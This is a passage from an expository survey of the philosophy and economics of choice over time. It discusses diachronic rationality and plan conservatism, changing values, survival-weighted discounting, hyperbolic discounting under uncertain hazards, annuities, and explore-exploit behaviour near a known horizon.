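According to Bratman, someone who governs herself over time has this self-governance as one of her aims. This aim gives Ana a reason each September to keep to her latest plan, though other reasons may outweigh it and the careers may still be non-comparable. She still has some self-governance over time because she has kept to her larger plan of entering a profession, but she has less than if she had stayed in law.

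It is less clear that rationality requires her to have this aim. Bratman answers that governing oneself over time is worth wanting, since he does not want to rely on a mere liking for mental tidiness. But nobody has to pursue everything worth wanting. In Bratman (2017), *Rational Planning Agency*, he therefore tries to show that planners are under rational pressure to have this particular aim. He calls the result a modest plan conservatism. He accepts that being a planner is useful in general, but thinks this does not fully explain why a planner should keep to her plan in a particular case.

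The theory also must not require people to carry out pointless plans. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a person gets a large reward if she decides today to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make her ill. She receives the reward before it is time to drink and keeps it whether or not she drinks, so following through on her decision would do her no good. Bratman compares her with a woman who decides in the morning to have only one glass of wine at a party, and who will want more when she gets there. He argues that a plan usually extends to the time when the planner looks back on it. The first woman would regret having drunk the toxin, while the second would regret having given up her resolution, so self-governance over time supports only the second plan.

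In the party example, the later regret provides much of the reason that the earlier decision was supposed to provide. Ana's case is a better test of Bratman's idea. She would regret it if she finished neither course, but this gives her no reason to prefer law to medicine, so only her earlier decision can provide one.

### Hedden's case for judging one moment at a time

Brian Hedden rejects all basic requirements of this kind. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, a paper about belief, defends two principles:

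- *Synchronicity*: the attitudes a person ought to have at one time do not depend directly on her attitudes at other times.
- *Impartiality*: a person's beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

The past can still matter indirectly. Ana should take account of what she remembers and of how far she has got with her training.

Hedden's argument for both principles comes from puzzles about personal identity. A machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and makes one exact copy of her in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one copy, both or neither. Hedden thinks we can know what each copy ought to believe without settling this, because it depends only on that copy's evidence. Requirements of rationality should therefore not depend on who is the same person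 as whom. Another argument supports only Synchronicity. If being rational means thinking sensibly from one's own perspective, and a person's perspective consists of her present mental state, then her past attitudes matter only through their effects on that state.

Now suppose Ana steps into the machine after a year of law, and the San Francisco copy enrols in medicine. It would be strange to have to decide whether this copy is really Ana before judging her choice. But Bratman could reply that both copies inherit Ana's intention to become a lawyer, and that this link matters even if neither is Ana.

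Hedden's theory has to explain why some changes of mind look clearly wrong. His example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who believes four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without new evidence. Hedden thinks people with the same evidence ought to have the same beliefs, and that this also applies to one person at different times. At least three of Frank's four beliefs are therefore irrational when he holds them. Grčki (2020), in *Planning, Reasons and Rationality over Time*, still counts changes of mind without a reason among the clear cases of irrationality that Hedden's view cannot explain.

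Ana is a harder case for Hedden than Frank is. Her reasons permit either choice, so she has made no mistake in any single year. By Hedden's principles, her series of choices should be no more irrational than the choices of ten students with the same reasons, five of whom choose law and five medicine.

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, accepts Hedden's internalism but argues that it does not rule out requirements across time. He compares Hedden's reasoning with Zeno's paradox of the arrow. An arrow does not change position at any single instant, but it does move. Similarly, nobody can disobey the order "Don't move!" at a single instant, but it is easy to disobey over a minute. If what is rational for someone at a moment depends on her mind at that moment, what is rational for her over a year can depend on her mind over that year. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, a review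 of Hedden's book, quotes a stronger version of Synchronicity, on which every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. This version excludes requirements across time, but the argument from internalism does not establish it.

Podgorski proposes that some requirements govern mental processes such as reasoning, in which one state causes another. Because these requirements concern causal links between mental states, they can be applied without a theory of personal identity. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden finds Podgorski's examples unconvincing, but concedes that there might be requirements on reasoning, provided they derive from more basic requirements that apply at single times. Ana would not clearly violate Podgorski's requirements anyway, since she may reason well every September. To criticise her, one would need a requirement on the whole pursuit of a career, which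 would be close to Bratman's view.

### Why there might only seem to be a demand

If Ana has done nothing irrational, we need to explain why so many people would think she has. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody, 2019) offers an explanation based on two game shows. In one, box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. The contestant first puts a 50-dollar voucher in one of the boxes, then chooses a box to keep. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in box B. Then she changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher, which looks irrational.

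In the other show, she prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise. She knows only that the ranch has a five-in-six chance of being in box B, so she puts the voucher there. The ranch turns out to be in box A, so she again takes her holiday without the voucher, but this time she seems blameless.

She lost 50 dollars both times, and each time her first move could have been a sensible bet. Putting the voucher with the beach holiday was reasonable if she thought she was at least as likely to keep her preference as to lose it. Doody thinks the difference is that in the first show she could have hidden her change of mind by taking box B, which would have made everything seem to go to plan. In the second show the audience knew the odds and could work out what she wanted, so she could not have hidden her bad luck.

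Doody argues that people want to be able to tell flattering and plausible stories about themselves. Other people prefer to cooperate with someone who is predictable and does not lose bets, and over time people have come to want such stories for their own sake, even in private. He compares this desire to the taste for sweetness, which probably developed because sugar provides energy, but which also makes people enjoy artificial sweeteners. If the desire is strong enough, the contestant makes a mistake by her own present standards when she takes the skiing holiday.

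This explanation fits Ana's first switch well, since she could have hidden any doubts by staying in law. Once she has switched, staying in medicine won't hide the lost year, though another switch would make her look even less reliable. The explanation works less well for an imaginary agent that cares only about money, because such an agent would also seem irrational if it kept losing money in this way. Doody replies that intuitions about such agents are not fully trustworthy. He leaves open whether there are real requirements across time. But if he is right about the desire, intuitions about cases like Ana's are weaker evidence for such requirements.

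Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, questions how far the demand for coherence extends. In an experiment he describes, students compared two jobs, one paying 31,500 dollars with 15 days' holiday and the other 36,500 dollars with 5 days. Most chose the better-paid job. They then said what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday as good as the first job. Most named more than 36,500 dollars, which implied that they preferred the first job. Kim concludes that people often construct their preferences for the problem in front of them, and that the basic demand for coherence applies within a single decision problem.

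Kim considers the reply that all decisions belong to one large problem of how to live, so preferences should be coherent across all of them. He objects that this would require people to consider every possible state of the world in complete detail. No human can do that, so the demand does not apply to humans. Making it would be as pointless as asking people to rank dog whistles they cannot hear. Kim is objecting to a demand on all of a person's preferences at one time, but his objection also affects the idea that a rational life maximises a single, completely specified objective.

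It does little to excuse Ana. She does not have to imagine every possible life to finish a four-year course, and her yearly choices look more like one problem that she keeps reopening than ten separate problems. Kim still wants to keep some rational demands that hold across different problems, but thinks people can meet them to varying degrees.

### When every choice makes sense and the series does not

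Ana's choices leave her worse off by the standards she held in every year, since all her selves agree that finishing either course is better than finishing neither. By contrast, the selves of the savers who overvalued the present disagreed about how to divide the food.

Doody gives a simpler example, in which someone pays a nickel to trade a banana for an apple and another nickel to trade back. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a case with a worse outcome, in which a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can receive 10,000 dollars for permanently turning the current up one step. He cannot feel the difference between one step and the next, so he always prefers to take the money. He ends up in such pain that he would gladly give back his fortune to return to the start. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, is willing to grant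 that each step satisfies the man's preferences better than stopping would. But he argues that the man still ought not to take some of the steps, because they fail another requirement.

A defender of time-slice rationality could answer that the better series was never available as a single choice. In September Ana can decide to enrol in law, but whether she finishes depends on what she decides in three later Septembers. This answer is too strong if it implies that nobody can ever choose to become a lawyer. Fullhart offers a more general defence, arguing that a theory can be consistent and able to guide action even if it leads people to avoidable outcomes that are bad by its own standards. If he is right, Ana's bad result does not refute Hedden's view.

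Hedden's view also gives more grounds for criticising Ana than it first appears to, because her record is evidence of how likely she is to switch again. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she will switch each September. If she stays in law after one year, she has two more Septembers in which she might leave, so her chance of finishing without a break is 1/4. If she starts medicine, she has three, so her chance is 1/8. After three years of law, her chance would be 1 if she stayed and 1/8 if she started medicine. Doubling her chance of finishing may not settle a choice between careers she cannot compare, but multiplying it by eight presumably would.

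If she is certain to switch every year, staying in law this September gains her nothing. A sophisticated planner in her position would look for a way to bind herself, such as a scholarship she must repay if she leaves, or would choose a career that takes only one year of training. If she started another four-year course confident that she would finish it, she would be ignoring her evidence, which is a mistake at a single time. Bratman, however, would not count binding herself as self-governance. He thinks Ulysses managed himself successfully when he had his crew tie him to the mast, but did not govern himself while the sirens sang.

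A separate requirement across time is therefore needed only to criticise switches that Ana had good reason to think would be her last. Her first switch might be one of these, and perhaps her second, but it would be hard to include her fifth. Most of what looks irrational about her ten years comes from her failure to learn about herself.

### When values change

Unlike Ana, many people change their values over time. Nagel considered a young man who values risk and spontaneity and expects to value security and status in twenty years. If the young man thinks those later values are worthless, he may see no reason to provide for them. Prudence requires him to respect his future reasons, but he denies that his future values will give him any.

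L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned any other way and also change what she cares about. Paul's best-known examples are having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. Someone who has never had such an experience cannot know what it will be like for her, so she cannot assign it a value in the usual way. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

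The main objection is that a person can estimate how good an outcome would be without knowing what it is like. A woman deciding whether to have children can ask parents, as Mintoff's appeal to ready-made ways of life recommends, or look at studies of how satisfied they are. Paul answers that deciding only on this basis would leave out her own point of view. Such estimates seem to solve the problem of ignorance, at least roughly, but they leave open whose values she should use. Parents may be satisfied partly because having children changed what they wanted, and she might be equally satisfied, by different standards, without any.

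Richard Pettigrew takes up this question in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that a person should combine the values of her past, present and future selves. If $u_i(a)$ is how good option $a$ is by the values of self $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight that self receives, she should choose the option with the highest

$$U(a) = \sum_i w_i \, u_i(a).$$

Suppose Miguel, Little's 20-year-old student, is choosing between a career in the city and a life in his home town. By his present values, the city is worth 8 and the town 5. By the values he expects to have at 40, the city is worth 3 and the town 9. If both sets of values get equal weight, the town scores higher, 7 to 5.5. If his present values get 70% of the weight, the city scores higher, 6.5 to 6.2.

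The main objection to this proposal is that it requires a common scale. If both of the 40-year-old's numbers were doubled, they would represent his preferences equally well, since he would still prefer the town and make the same choices under risk. But with the same 70% weight on the present self, the town would now score higher, by 8.9 to 7.4. Pettigrew thinks people can compare the strength of values held at different ages, but Miguel has not yet had the values he would need to compare.

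If Miguel always gives 70% of the weight to his present self, he will choose the city at 20, but at 40 he will prefer the town by 7.8 to 4.5 on the original numbers. Fixing the weight for each age would prevent this reversal, as it does with discounting, but if being the present self justifies extra weight at 20, it does so equally at 40. Miguel also needs a reason to count the values he will have at 40 while ignoring a stranger's, a challenge Parfit raised against the self-interest theory.

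## Not knowing when one will die

Miguel may also die before he is 40, which gives him a reason to put less weight on how his life will be at that age. Unlike a bias towards the present, giving it less weight for this reason need not make him change his mind later.

### Weighting each date by the chance of being alive

The economist Menahem Yaari brought the risk of death into the theory of saving, as the title of Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, indicates. Let $S(t)$ be the chance, judged at date 0, that a person will be alive at date $t$. If she plans to consume $c_t$ at each date, her expected lifetime utility is

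$$\sum_{t \ge 0} S(t)\,u(c_t) .$$

If she is also impatient for other reasons, each term has a second factor $\delta^t$. The model treats her survival chances as fixed and ranks only ways of spending, so it doesn't determine how much a longer life would be worth to her.

Now suppose she reaches age $k$. Her chance of living to date $t$ has risen to $S(t)/S(k)$, so the rest of her plan is worth

$$\sum_{t \ge k} \frac{S(t)}{S(k)}\,u(c_t) = \frac{1}{S(k)} \sum_{t \ge k} S(t)\,u(c_t) .$$

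Surviving divides every later weight by the same number, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition for stable plans requires. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves a more general result for people who update their survival chances correctly and whose impatience, apart from the risk of death, depends only on delay. They are time consistent exactly when that remaining impatience is geometric, whatever pattern their risk of death follows.

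Suppose a woman's chances of being alive at dates 0 to 3 are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. She can have either 10 units of utility at date 2 or 18 at date 3.

| Seen from | Chance of reaching date 2 | Chance of reaching date 3 | Value of 10 at date 2 | Value of 18 at date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Date 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Date 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 10 | 9 |

The two values rise in the same proportion, so she always prefers the 10. Her plan for date 2 applied only if she was still alive then, so finding herself alive gives her no reason to revise it.

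She would go wrong if she attached the numbers 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to delays instead of dates. At date 0 she would still choose the 10. But at date 1 she would calculate as if her life had just begun, valuing the 10 at 9 and the 18 at 10.8, and would switch to the 18.

### Constant and rising hazards

If the hazard rate $h$ is constant, the probability of surviving to time $t$ is $S(t) = (1-h)^t$, which gives the same geometric weights as for an agent with a random end. The economist Olivier Blanchard assumed a constant hazard rate in a 1985 model of "perpetual youth", in which people have the same remaining life expectancy at every age. Drouhin calls this assumption obviously unrealistic.

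The human hazard rate rises steeply. In 1825 Benjamin Gompertz observed that over much of adult life it grows exponentially with age. Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, gives a version in which the hazard per year at age $x$ is

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{9.5}\exp\!\left(\frac{x-89.3}{9.5}\right).$$

The chance of dying within the next year doubles about every six and a half years. It is 0.9% at 65, 6.8% at 85 and 18% at 95. Suppose a woman has no reason for impatience except this risk, and cares only about the amount she can expect to receive. At 65, she would want about 101 units next year in return for giving up 100 now. She would want about 107 at 85 and 122 at 95. She becomes much more impatient as she ages, but she never changes her mind, because at 65 she would already have asked for 122 units at age 96 in return for giving up 100 at age 95.

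Ordinary mortality therefore produces the opposite of hyperbolic discounting. At 65, she minds a year's delay more if it starts at 95 than if it starts now, whereas people in experiments usually mind a delay most when it starts now.

It is also unclear how closely people's impatience follows their risk of death. In a South African study, *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability*, people in very poor health discounted the future heavily, as Yaari's model suggests. But so did people in very good health, and age did not predict discounting. Institut Louis Bachelier's *Rational time preference and the life horizon* (2024) summarises work by Luc Arrondel and André Masson, who found that time preferences in a French household survey were stable overall between 2007 and 2020. Studies of the Covid-19 pandemic also found no significant change in preferences.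 These pandemic findings are weak evidence against the model, however, because the pandemic added little to most people's yearly risk of death.

### When the hazard rate is unknown

Death is only one reason a person might not receive a future reward. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* gives the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen, when a flock of crows may eat them first. If crows arrive at a known constant rate, the blackbird should discount the fruit geometrically. But a blackbird new to the area may not know the rate.

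Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that such ignorance can lead to hyperbolic weights. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out the mathematics. If the hazard rate is $\lambda$, the chance that a reward is still available after time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Suppose the agent does not know $\lambda$ and gives it an exponential prior, with density $\frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}$ and mean $k$. The weight on a reward at delay $t$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over this prior:

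$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{t+1/k} = \frac{1}{1+kt} .$$

The weight given to a future reward falls more slowly as the delay grows, because a reward that has lasted a long time probably has a low hazard rate. If it is still there after a month, it is unlikely to disappear in one more day.

The woman who had to choose between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 dollars in 31 days used weights of this shape, with $k=0.2$, and changed her mind. Now suppose a second woman has the same weights because she does not know how reliable the person promising the money is. At first she also prefers the 110 dollars. After thirty days the promise still stands, so she updates her beliefs. Her expected hazard rate falls from 20% a day to $0.2/(1+0.2\times 30)$, or 2.9%, and her weight on a further $n$ days becomes

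$$\frac{1+0.2\times 30}{1+0.2\,(30+n)} = \frac{7}{7+0.2n} .$$

The 110 dollars is now worth 106.9 to her, so she waits for it. The first woman switched to the 100 dollars because she went back to her original weights.

If a researcher asked both women about every delay on the first day, the women would give the same answers. Hyperbolic-looking answers on one day are therefore not evidence of irrationality. In all the experiments Halevy knew of when he wrote in 2005, researchers had asked their questions at a single time, whereas his own later experiment involved asking at more than one time.

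The second woman may still look inconsistent to a careless observer. On day 30, if a stranger offers her 100 dollars that day or 110 the next, she will take the 100 because she has learned nothing about the stranger's reliability.

Halevy gives a simpler example. Suppose some people always keep their promises and others never do. Any delay then carries the risk that the promise was worthless, but a longer delay does not increase that risk. He cites a 1956 study by Alvin Mahrer, in which children chose delayed rewards more often after researchers strengthened their trust in the person making the promise.

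*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* divides Sozou's hypothesis into two assumptions. The first is that people's estimate of their chance of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay. The second is that they value the reward at its expected amount, so they don't mind the wait itself. Story and colleagues report evidence for the first assumption from Takahashi and colleagues, who also found that people who expected this chance to fall faster discounted more. This fits Sozou's account but does not rule out that people also dislike waiting.

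### Real changes of mind

Sozou's model cannot explain why people change their plans as a date approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin take an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven unpleasant hours on their tax return on 1 April than eight on 15 April. As 1 April approaches, they want to put it off. Uncertainty about the hazard rate should make them more determined to do it on 1 April, because a chore that has not gone away by late March is less likely to go away in the following fortnight than they thought in February.

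Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that such reversals come from uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose the blackbird can wait for raspberries worth 100 units, due in five hours, or for blackberries worth 125, due in ten. Crows arrive at a rate of 10% an hour. At the start, each fruit also has an 8% chance of ripening in any given hour before it is due. By their formula, the raspberries are worth 68 at first and the blackberries 72. If neither has ripened after four hours, the raspberries are worth 91 and the blackberries 87.

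The blackberries appealed to the bird largely because they might ripen early, and much of that chance has now gone. Switching to the raspberries is a sensible response to new information, so the bird is time consistent. Dasgupta and Maskin think natural selection may have given animals and people urges that suit such situations but can mislead them when dates are fixed. That would explain why someone puts off a tax return even though its deadline cannot come early.

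Halevy tries to extend Sozou's idea to death. In his model, each person's hazard rate rises with age as Gompertz described, but people do not know how frail they are. The longer they live, the more robust they conclude they are. If they learn this faster than ageing raises their hazard rate, their expected hazard rate falls.

The condition for this is hard to meet. With an exponential prior, her initial expected hazard rate must be higher than the rate at which ageing increases it. In Milevsky's version, ageing increases the hazard rate by about 11% a year, so she would have to start out expecting a roughly one-in-ten chance of dying within a year. With a more realistic expected hazard rate of one in a thousand, she would need a much wider prior, with a standard deviation about ten times its mean. Doubts about whether promises will be kept are therefore a more plausible source of hyperbolic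 answers than doubts about one's own survival.

### Giving extra weight to certainty

Yaari's agent is consistent because she multiplies utility by the probability itself. Suppose instead that the woman with survival chances of 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 gives certainty a weight of 1 and any chance $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 a weight of $0.25+0.5p$. At date 0 she values the 10 units at 5.5 and the 18 units at 7.2, so she plans to wait for the 18. At date 1 the values are 5.8 and 7.5, so she still plans to wait. But at date 2 she is certain to get the 10 and has only an even chance of living to get the 18. The values are now 10 and 9, so she takes the 10, changing her plan even though she has updated her chances correctly.

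The problem is that her weights do not multiply as probabilities do. At age $k$ she gives date $t$ the weight $w(S(t)/S(k))$. This is proportional to $w(S(t))$ for all possible survival chances only if $w(pq)=w(p)\,w(q)$. Power functions such as $w(p)=p^2$ meet this condition, so someone who squares every probability is pessimistic but consistent. Drouhin reports that only power functions guarantee consistency.

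The psychologists Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma found evidence that certainty affects the preference for immediate rewards. When they offered people 100 guilders now or 110 guilders in four weeks, 82% took the smaller sum. When each option had only a 50% chance of paying, 39% did. When both payments were moved 26 weeks later, 37% took the smaller sum if payment was certain and 33% if it had a 50% chance. If people simply disliked waiting more when the wait began at once, halving both probabilities should have made little difference.

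Halevy originally claimed that present bias was equivalent to a pattern in how people weight risks. Saito's comment, *Strotz Meets Allais*, showed that this was true in only one direction, and a reply to it, also called *Strotz meets Allais*, corrected both Halevy's claim and Saito's. *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time* (Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito, 2019) then gave complete conditions for people who regard only the present as certain.

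### Mistaken beliefs about survival

Being wrong about one's survival does not by itself cause inconsistency. A woman who is convinced she will not live past 75 uses the wrong numbers for $S(t)$, but as long as she updates them correctly, reaching 60 still multiplies all the remaining weights by the same factor. She becomes inconsistent if her later beliefs are not correct updates of her earlier ones.

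*The Impact of Biases in Survival Beliefs on Savings Behavior* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2017) compares people's estimates of their own survival chances in the Health and Retirement Study with life tables. On average, 50-year-olds underestimated their chance of living to 80 by about 15 percentage points, while 85-year-olds overestimated their chance of living to 95 by about 18. People younger than about 70 tended to underestimate their chances, and older people tended to overestimate them.

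Groneck and colleagues explain this with a weighting function like the one above, which pulls every chance towards a fixed value. With the numbers used above, that value is 50%, and the function would produce an error of 15 points for a true chance of 80% and 18 points for a true chance of 14%. But people who are unsure may also answer near 50% without acting on that answer, so the mistakes that affect their saving may be smaller than those in the survey.

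These averages also do not prove that anyone's beliefs are inconsistent. Halevy cites surveys in which people judged their chance of reaching one age fairly accurately but overestimated their chance of going on to a later one. He suggests they expected that surviving to the first age would show them they were robust. A better test would follow the same people over time. At 50, a woman's estimate of her chance of reaching 95 should equal her estimate of her chance of reaching 85, multiplied by the chance she expects to have, if she reaches 85, of living to 95.

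Such beliefs could affect how much people save. Suppose a retired woman lives on savings that earn no interest. If her utility is logarithmic and she discounts the future only for the chance that she will die, the best amount to spend this year is her savings divided by the number of years she can expect to live, counting this one. If she can expect 20 years but believes it is 17, she spends 18% too much. If at a later age she can expect six years but believes it is eight, she spends 25% too little.

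This resembles two puzzles in household data. Young people save less than the standard model predicts, and old people hold on to their savings for longer. But Groneck and colleagues show that biased beliefs need not explain both. In their three-period model, people save too much in old age exactly when they overestimate their survival then. This same overestimate also gives them a reason to save more when they are young, so they save too little at that age only if underestimating their survival has a larger effect. People who save too little when young end up with unusually large savings only if they later oversave enough to make up for it. Groneck and colleagues leave estimating the size of the effect to a companion study.

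Their model does have one advantage over the usual form of present bias, in which people reduce the weight on all future periods by the same fraction. The usual form can explain why the young save too little, but not why the old save too much.

### Annuities

An *annuity* pays an income for as long as the buyer lives. As a doctoral student at Stanford, Yaari became the first economist to include annuities in the standard model of lifetime saving, as *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari* recounts. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* (Barro and Friedman, 1977) gives a simple version of his result.

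Suppose the woman with survival chances of 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 has logarithmic utility and 56 units of wealth, which earn no interest. She does not care what happens to her money after she dies. Without an annuity, her planned spending must add up to 56. She does best when $S(t)/c_t$ is the same at every date, so she plans to spend 20, 18, 12 and 6 units. On average, 10.8 units are left over when she dies.

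At a fair price, a promise to pay her one unit at date $t$ if she is alive costs $S(t)$ units. Her budget is then

$$\sum_t S(t)\,c_t = 56 ,$$

and she still wants to maximise $\sum_t S(t)\ln c_t$. Her survival chances appear in both expressions and cancel out, so she spends the same amount at every date. They add up to 2.8, so she gets $56/2.8 = 20$ units per period for as long as she lives. The insurer can afford this because it keeps the money of customers who die early. For her, the annuity is as good as having 31% more wealth without one.

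Barro and Friedman conclude that the risk of death is no reason to prefer spending now if people can buy fair annuities. In Milevsky's mortality model, a 95-year-old wants 122 units next year for giving up 100 now, which is what a fair contract would pay her if she survived.

Yet few people choose to buy annuities. The most common explanation among economists is that people want to leave money to their heirs. If the woman valued what she left behind as much as her own spending, dying early would waste nothing and she would have little use for an annuity. Annuities also cost more than the fair price, because insurers have expenses and the people who buy annuities tend to live longer than average. In this example, putting everything into an annuity would still benefit her unless it cost over 31% more than the fair price. The gain would be smaller if she already had a public pension, which is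 itself an annuity.

Some people may also want to keep cash in case they need expensive care. They could buy separate insurance for this, but Arrondel and Masson think it unreasonable to expect savers to insure a greatly diminished later self that everyone hopes never to become. Arrondel and Masson therefore favour compulsory sharing of the cost of long-term care.

People who underestimate their chances of survival could see annuities as a bad bargain. If the woman thought her chances of being alive in the four periods were 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, an income of 20 units per period would seem worth 46 units instead of 56. But people over 70 tend to overestimate their survival, so they should find annuities especially attractive. Mistaken beliefs therefore explain little of the reluctance to buy annuities at that age.

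Barro and Friedman also ask whether people would be better off if they knew from the start when they would die. If the woman and her insurer both learned this at date 0, she would divide her 56 units equally among her remaining periods, spending all 56 if she had one period left but only 14 per period if she had four. Nobody could insure her against a long life once its length was known. If she could otherwise have had an annuity, knowing would therefore be as bad for her as losing 6% of her wealth. Without annuities, knowing would be as good for her as having 23% more wealth.

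Knowing when one will die also has benefits that this example leaves out. A woman who knew she would die at 25 would not spend her last years training to be a doctor. When Barro and Friedman let people invest in training, which raises their income in every later period, it is no longer clear whether people with access to annuities are better off knowing.

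## Knowing when the end will come

Knowing the last day of a job or the last round of a game, like knowing the date of one's death, makes it less worthwhile to give something up now for a later benefit. When several people know when the end will come, this can also change what each expects of the others.

### Investing and exploring near an end

Suppose a worker with $m$ years left before retirement can spend $x$ units on training that raises her income by $\sqrt{x}$ a year until then. Ignoring interest, she gains $m\sqrt{x} - x$, which is highest when $x = m^2/4$. She should spend 400 units with 40 years left, 100 with 20 and 25 with 10, so halving the time left cuts the best investment to a quarter. The best amount would change if she cared about what happened after retirement, as the farmer cared about the grain she left to her heirs.

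Trying something new is also an investment, because it can improve later choices. Suppose a familiar option pays 0.6 each time. An untried one either pays 1 every time or never pays anything, and the chance that it is the good kind is 0.2. One trial settles which it is. If $n$ choices remain, staying with the familiar option gives $0.6n$. Trying the new one and going back if it fails gives, on average,

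$$0.2\,n + 0.8 \times 0.6\,(n-1) = 0.68n - 0.48 .$$

This is greater than $0.6n$ only if $n$ is more than 6. The agent expects 0.2 from the trial instead of 0.6, an average loss of 0.4. Each later choice is worth 0.08 more on average, because there is a 0.2 chance of gaining 0.4. The agent therefore needs more than five later choices to come out ahead. It should also make the trial at once, since waiting only reduces the number of choices that can benefit.

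If there are many untried options of this kind, an agent with 20 choices should keep trying new ones until it finds a good one or has six choices left. If it hasn't found one by then, it should settle for the familiar option, just as the agent choosing between A and B should take the higher immediate payoff in its last three choices. An agent with a constant hazard rate of 10% always expects ten more choices, so it keeps exploring until it finds a good option or its life ends. An agent with a sliding horizon of six choices or fewer never explores, however long it lives.

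In real life, trying an option once seldom reveals everything about it. When payoffs vary, the best balance between exploring and using what one knows is usually too hard to compute, according to *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*. People therefore have to approximate it.

### The Horizon Task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, tested whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Thirty-one Princeton students each played 320 short games with two slot machines. Each machine paid between 1 and 100 points, and one paid more on average. In each game the computer dictated the first four choices. The student then had either one free choice or six, and could see on the screen how many were left.

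The dictated choices solve a problem in studying exploration. People who choose freely tend to pick whatever has paid well, so they know most about the options that look best. In half of these games, the students saw one payoff from one machine and three from the other, regardless of which machine was better. Wilson and colleagues then looked only at the first free choice, when students facing one choice and students facing six had the same kind of information. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that a player with one choice left cannot benefit from anything she learns.

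Apart from any preference for the left or right side, the model gives the chance of choosing the less familiar machine as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big[-(\Delta R+\alpha)/\sigma\big]} .$$

Here $\Delta R$ is how many more points the less familiar machine has given on average so far. The *information bonus* $\alpha$ is how many points a student would give up to learn about that machine, so a larger $\alpha$ means more *directed exploration*. When the noise $\sigma$ is larger, the choice depends less on the points and there is more *random exploration*, in which students try the worse-looking machine by chance.

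The information bonus and the noise were both higher when students had six choices, the bonus for 25 of the 30 students in the analysis and the noise for 28. With six choices, students chose the less familiar machine half the time even when it had paid 8 points less on average. An ideal player's bonus would also be larger with six choices, though not as large as the students', and an ideal player would have no noise. Wilson and colleagues suggest that random exploration may partly make up for a badly set bonus. This is plausible, but people might also think less carefully about a choice when they have five more to come.

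Later experiments support the distinction between the two kinds of exploration. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* found that magnetic brain stimulation affected directed but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that people who discounted the future more steeply did less directed exploring, as expected if people explore for the sake of later rewards. But *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* found no link between people's exploration in such games and their personality or psychiatric assessments, so it is unclear how much the games reveal about exploration in daily life. The effect of the horizon may also not extend to other species. Rats in a version of the task also sought information, but their exploration changed with the horizon in the opposite direction to people's.

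Older adults explore less at random, according to *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*. Having fewer years to live cannot justify this, because a game with six free choices is equally long for a player of 25 and a player of 75. The difference must come from something else, such as a change in how people make decisions or a habit they formed outside the laboratory.

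### Company in old age

The psychologist Laura Carstensen thinks that having less time left to live changes what people want. According to her socioemotional selectivity theory, people with plenty of time left prioritize learning and exploring, while those with little time left prioritize emotionally meaningful goals (Chu and Carstensen, 2022, *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*). This shift is the theory's explanation for why older adults tend to have better emotional well-being than younger ones.

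In the best-known experiments, people chose whether to spend a free half-hour with a close relative or friend, a new acquaintance who seemed to have much in common with them, or someone whose book they had read. Barbara Fredrickson and Carstensen found in 1990 that older people preferred familiar company more than younger people did, but younger people shared the preference when they imagined that they would soon move far away. In 1999, Helene Fung, Carstensen and Amy Lutz asked older people to imagine a medical advance that would give them 20 more healthy years, and the preference disappeared. They also found that young people in Hong Kong preferred familiar company shortly before the handover to China in 1997, but not a year later. The preference therefore seems to depend on expected endings as well as age. *Future Time Perspective in Occupational Teams* cites similar findings about people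 who see little time ahead.

These results fit the theory, but they do not show that people's goals change. The agent that stops trying new options when six choices remain has the same goal as before but less time to benefit from a discovery. Choosing between a new acquaintance and an old friend is like choosing between an untried option and a familiar one, so someone who had valued friendship equally all her life would also spend less time on new acquaintances as she aged.

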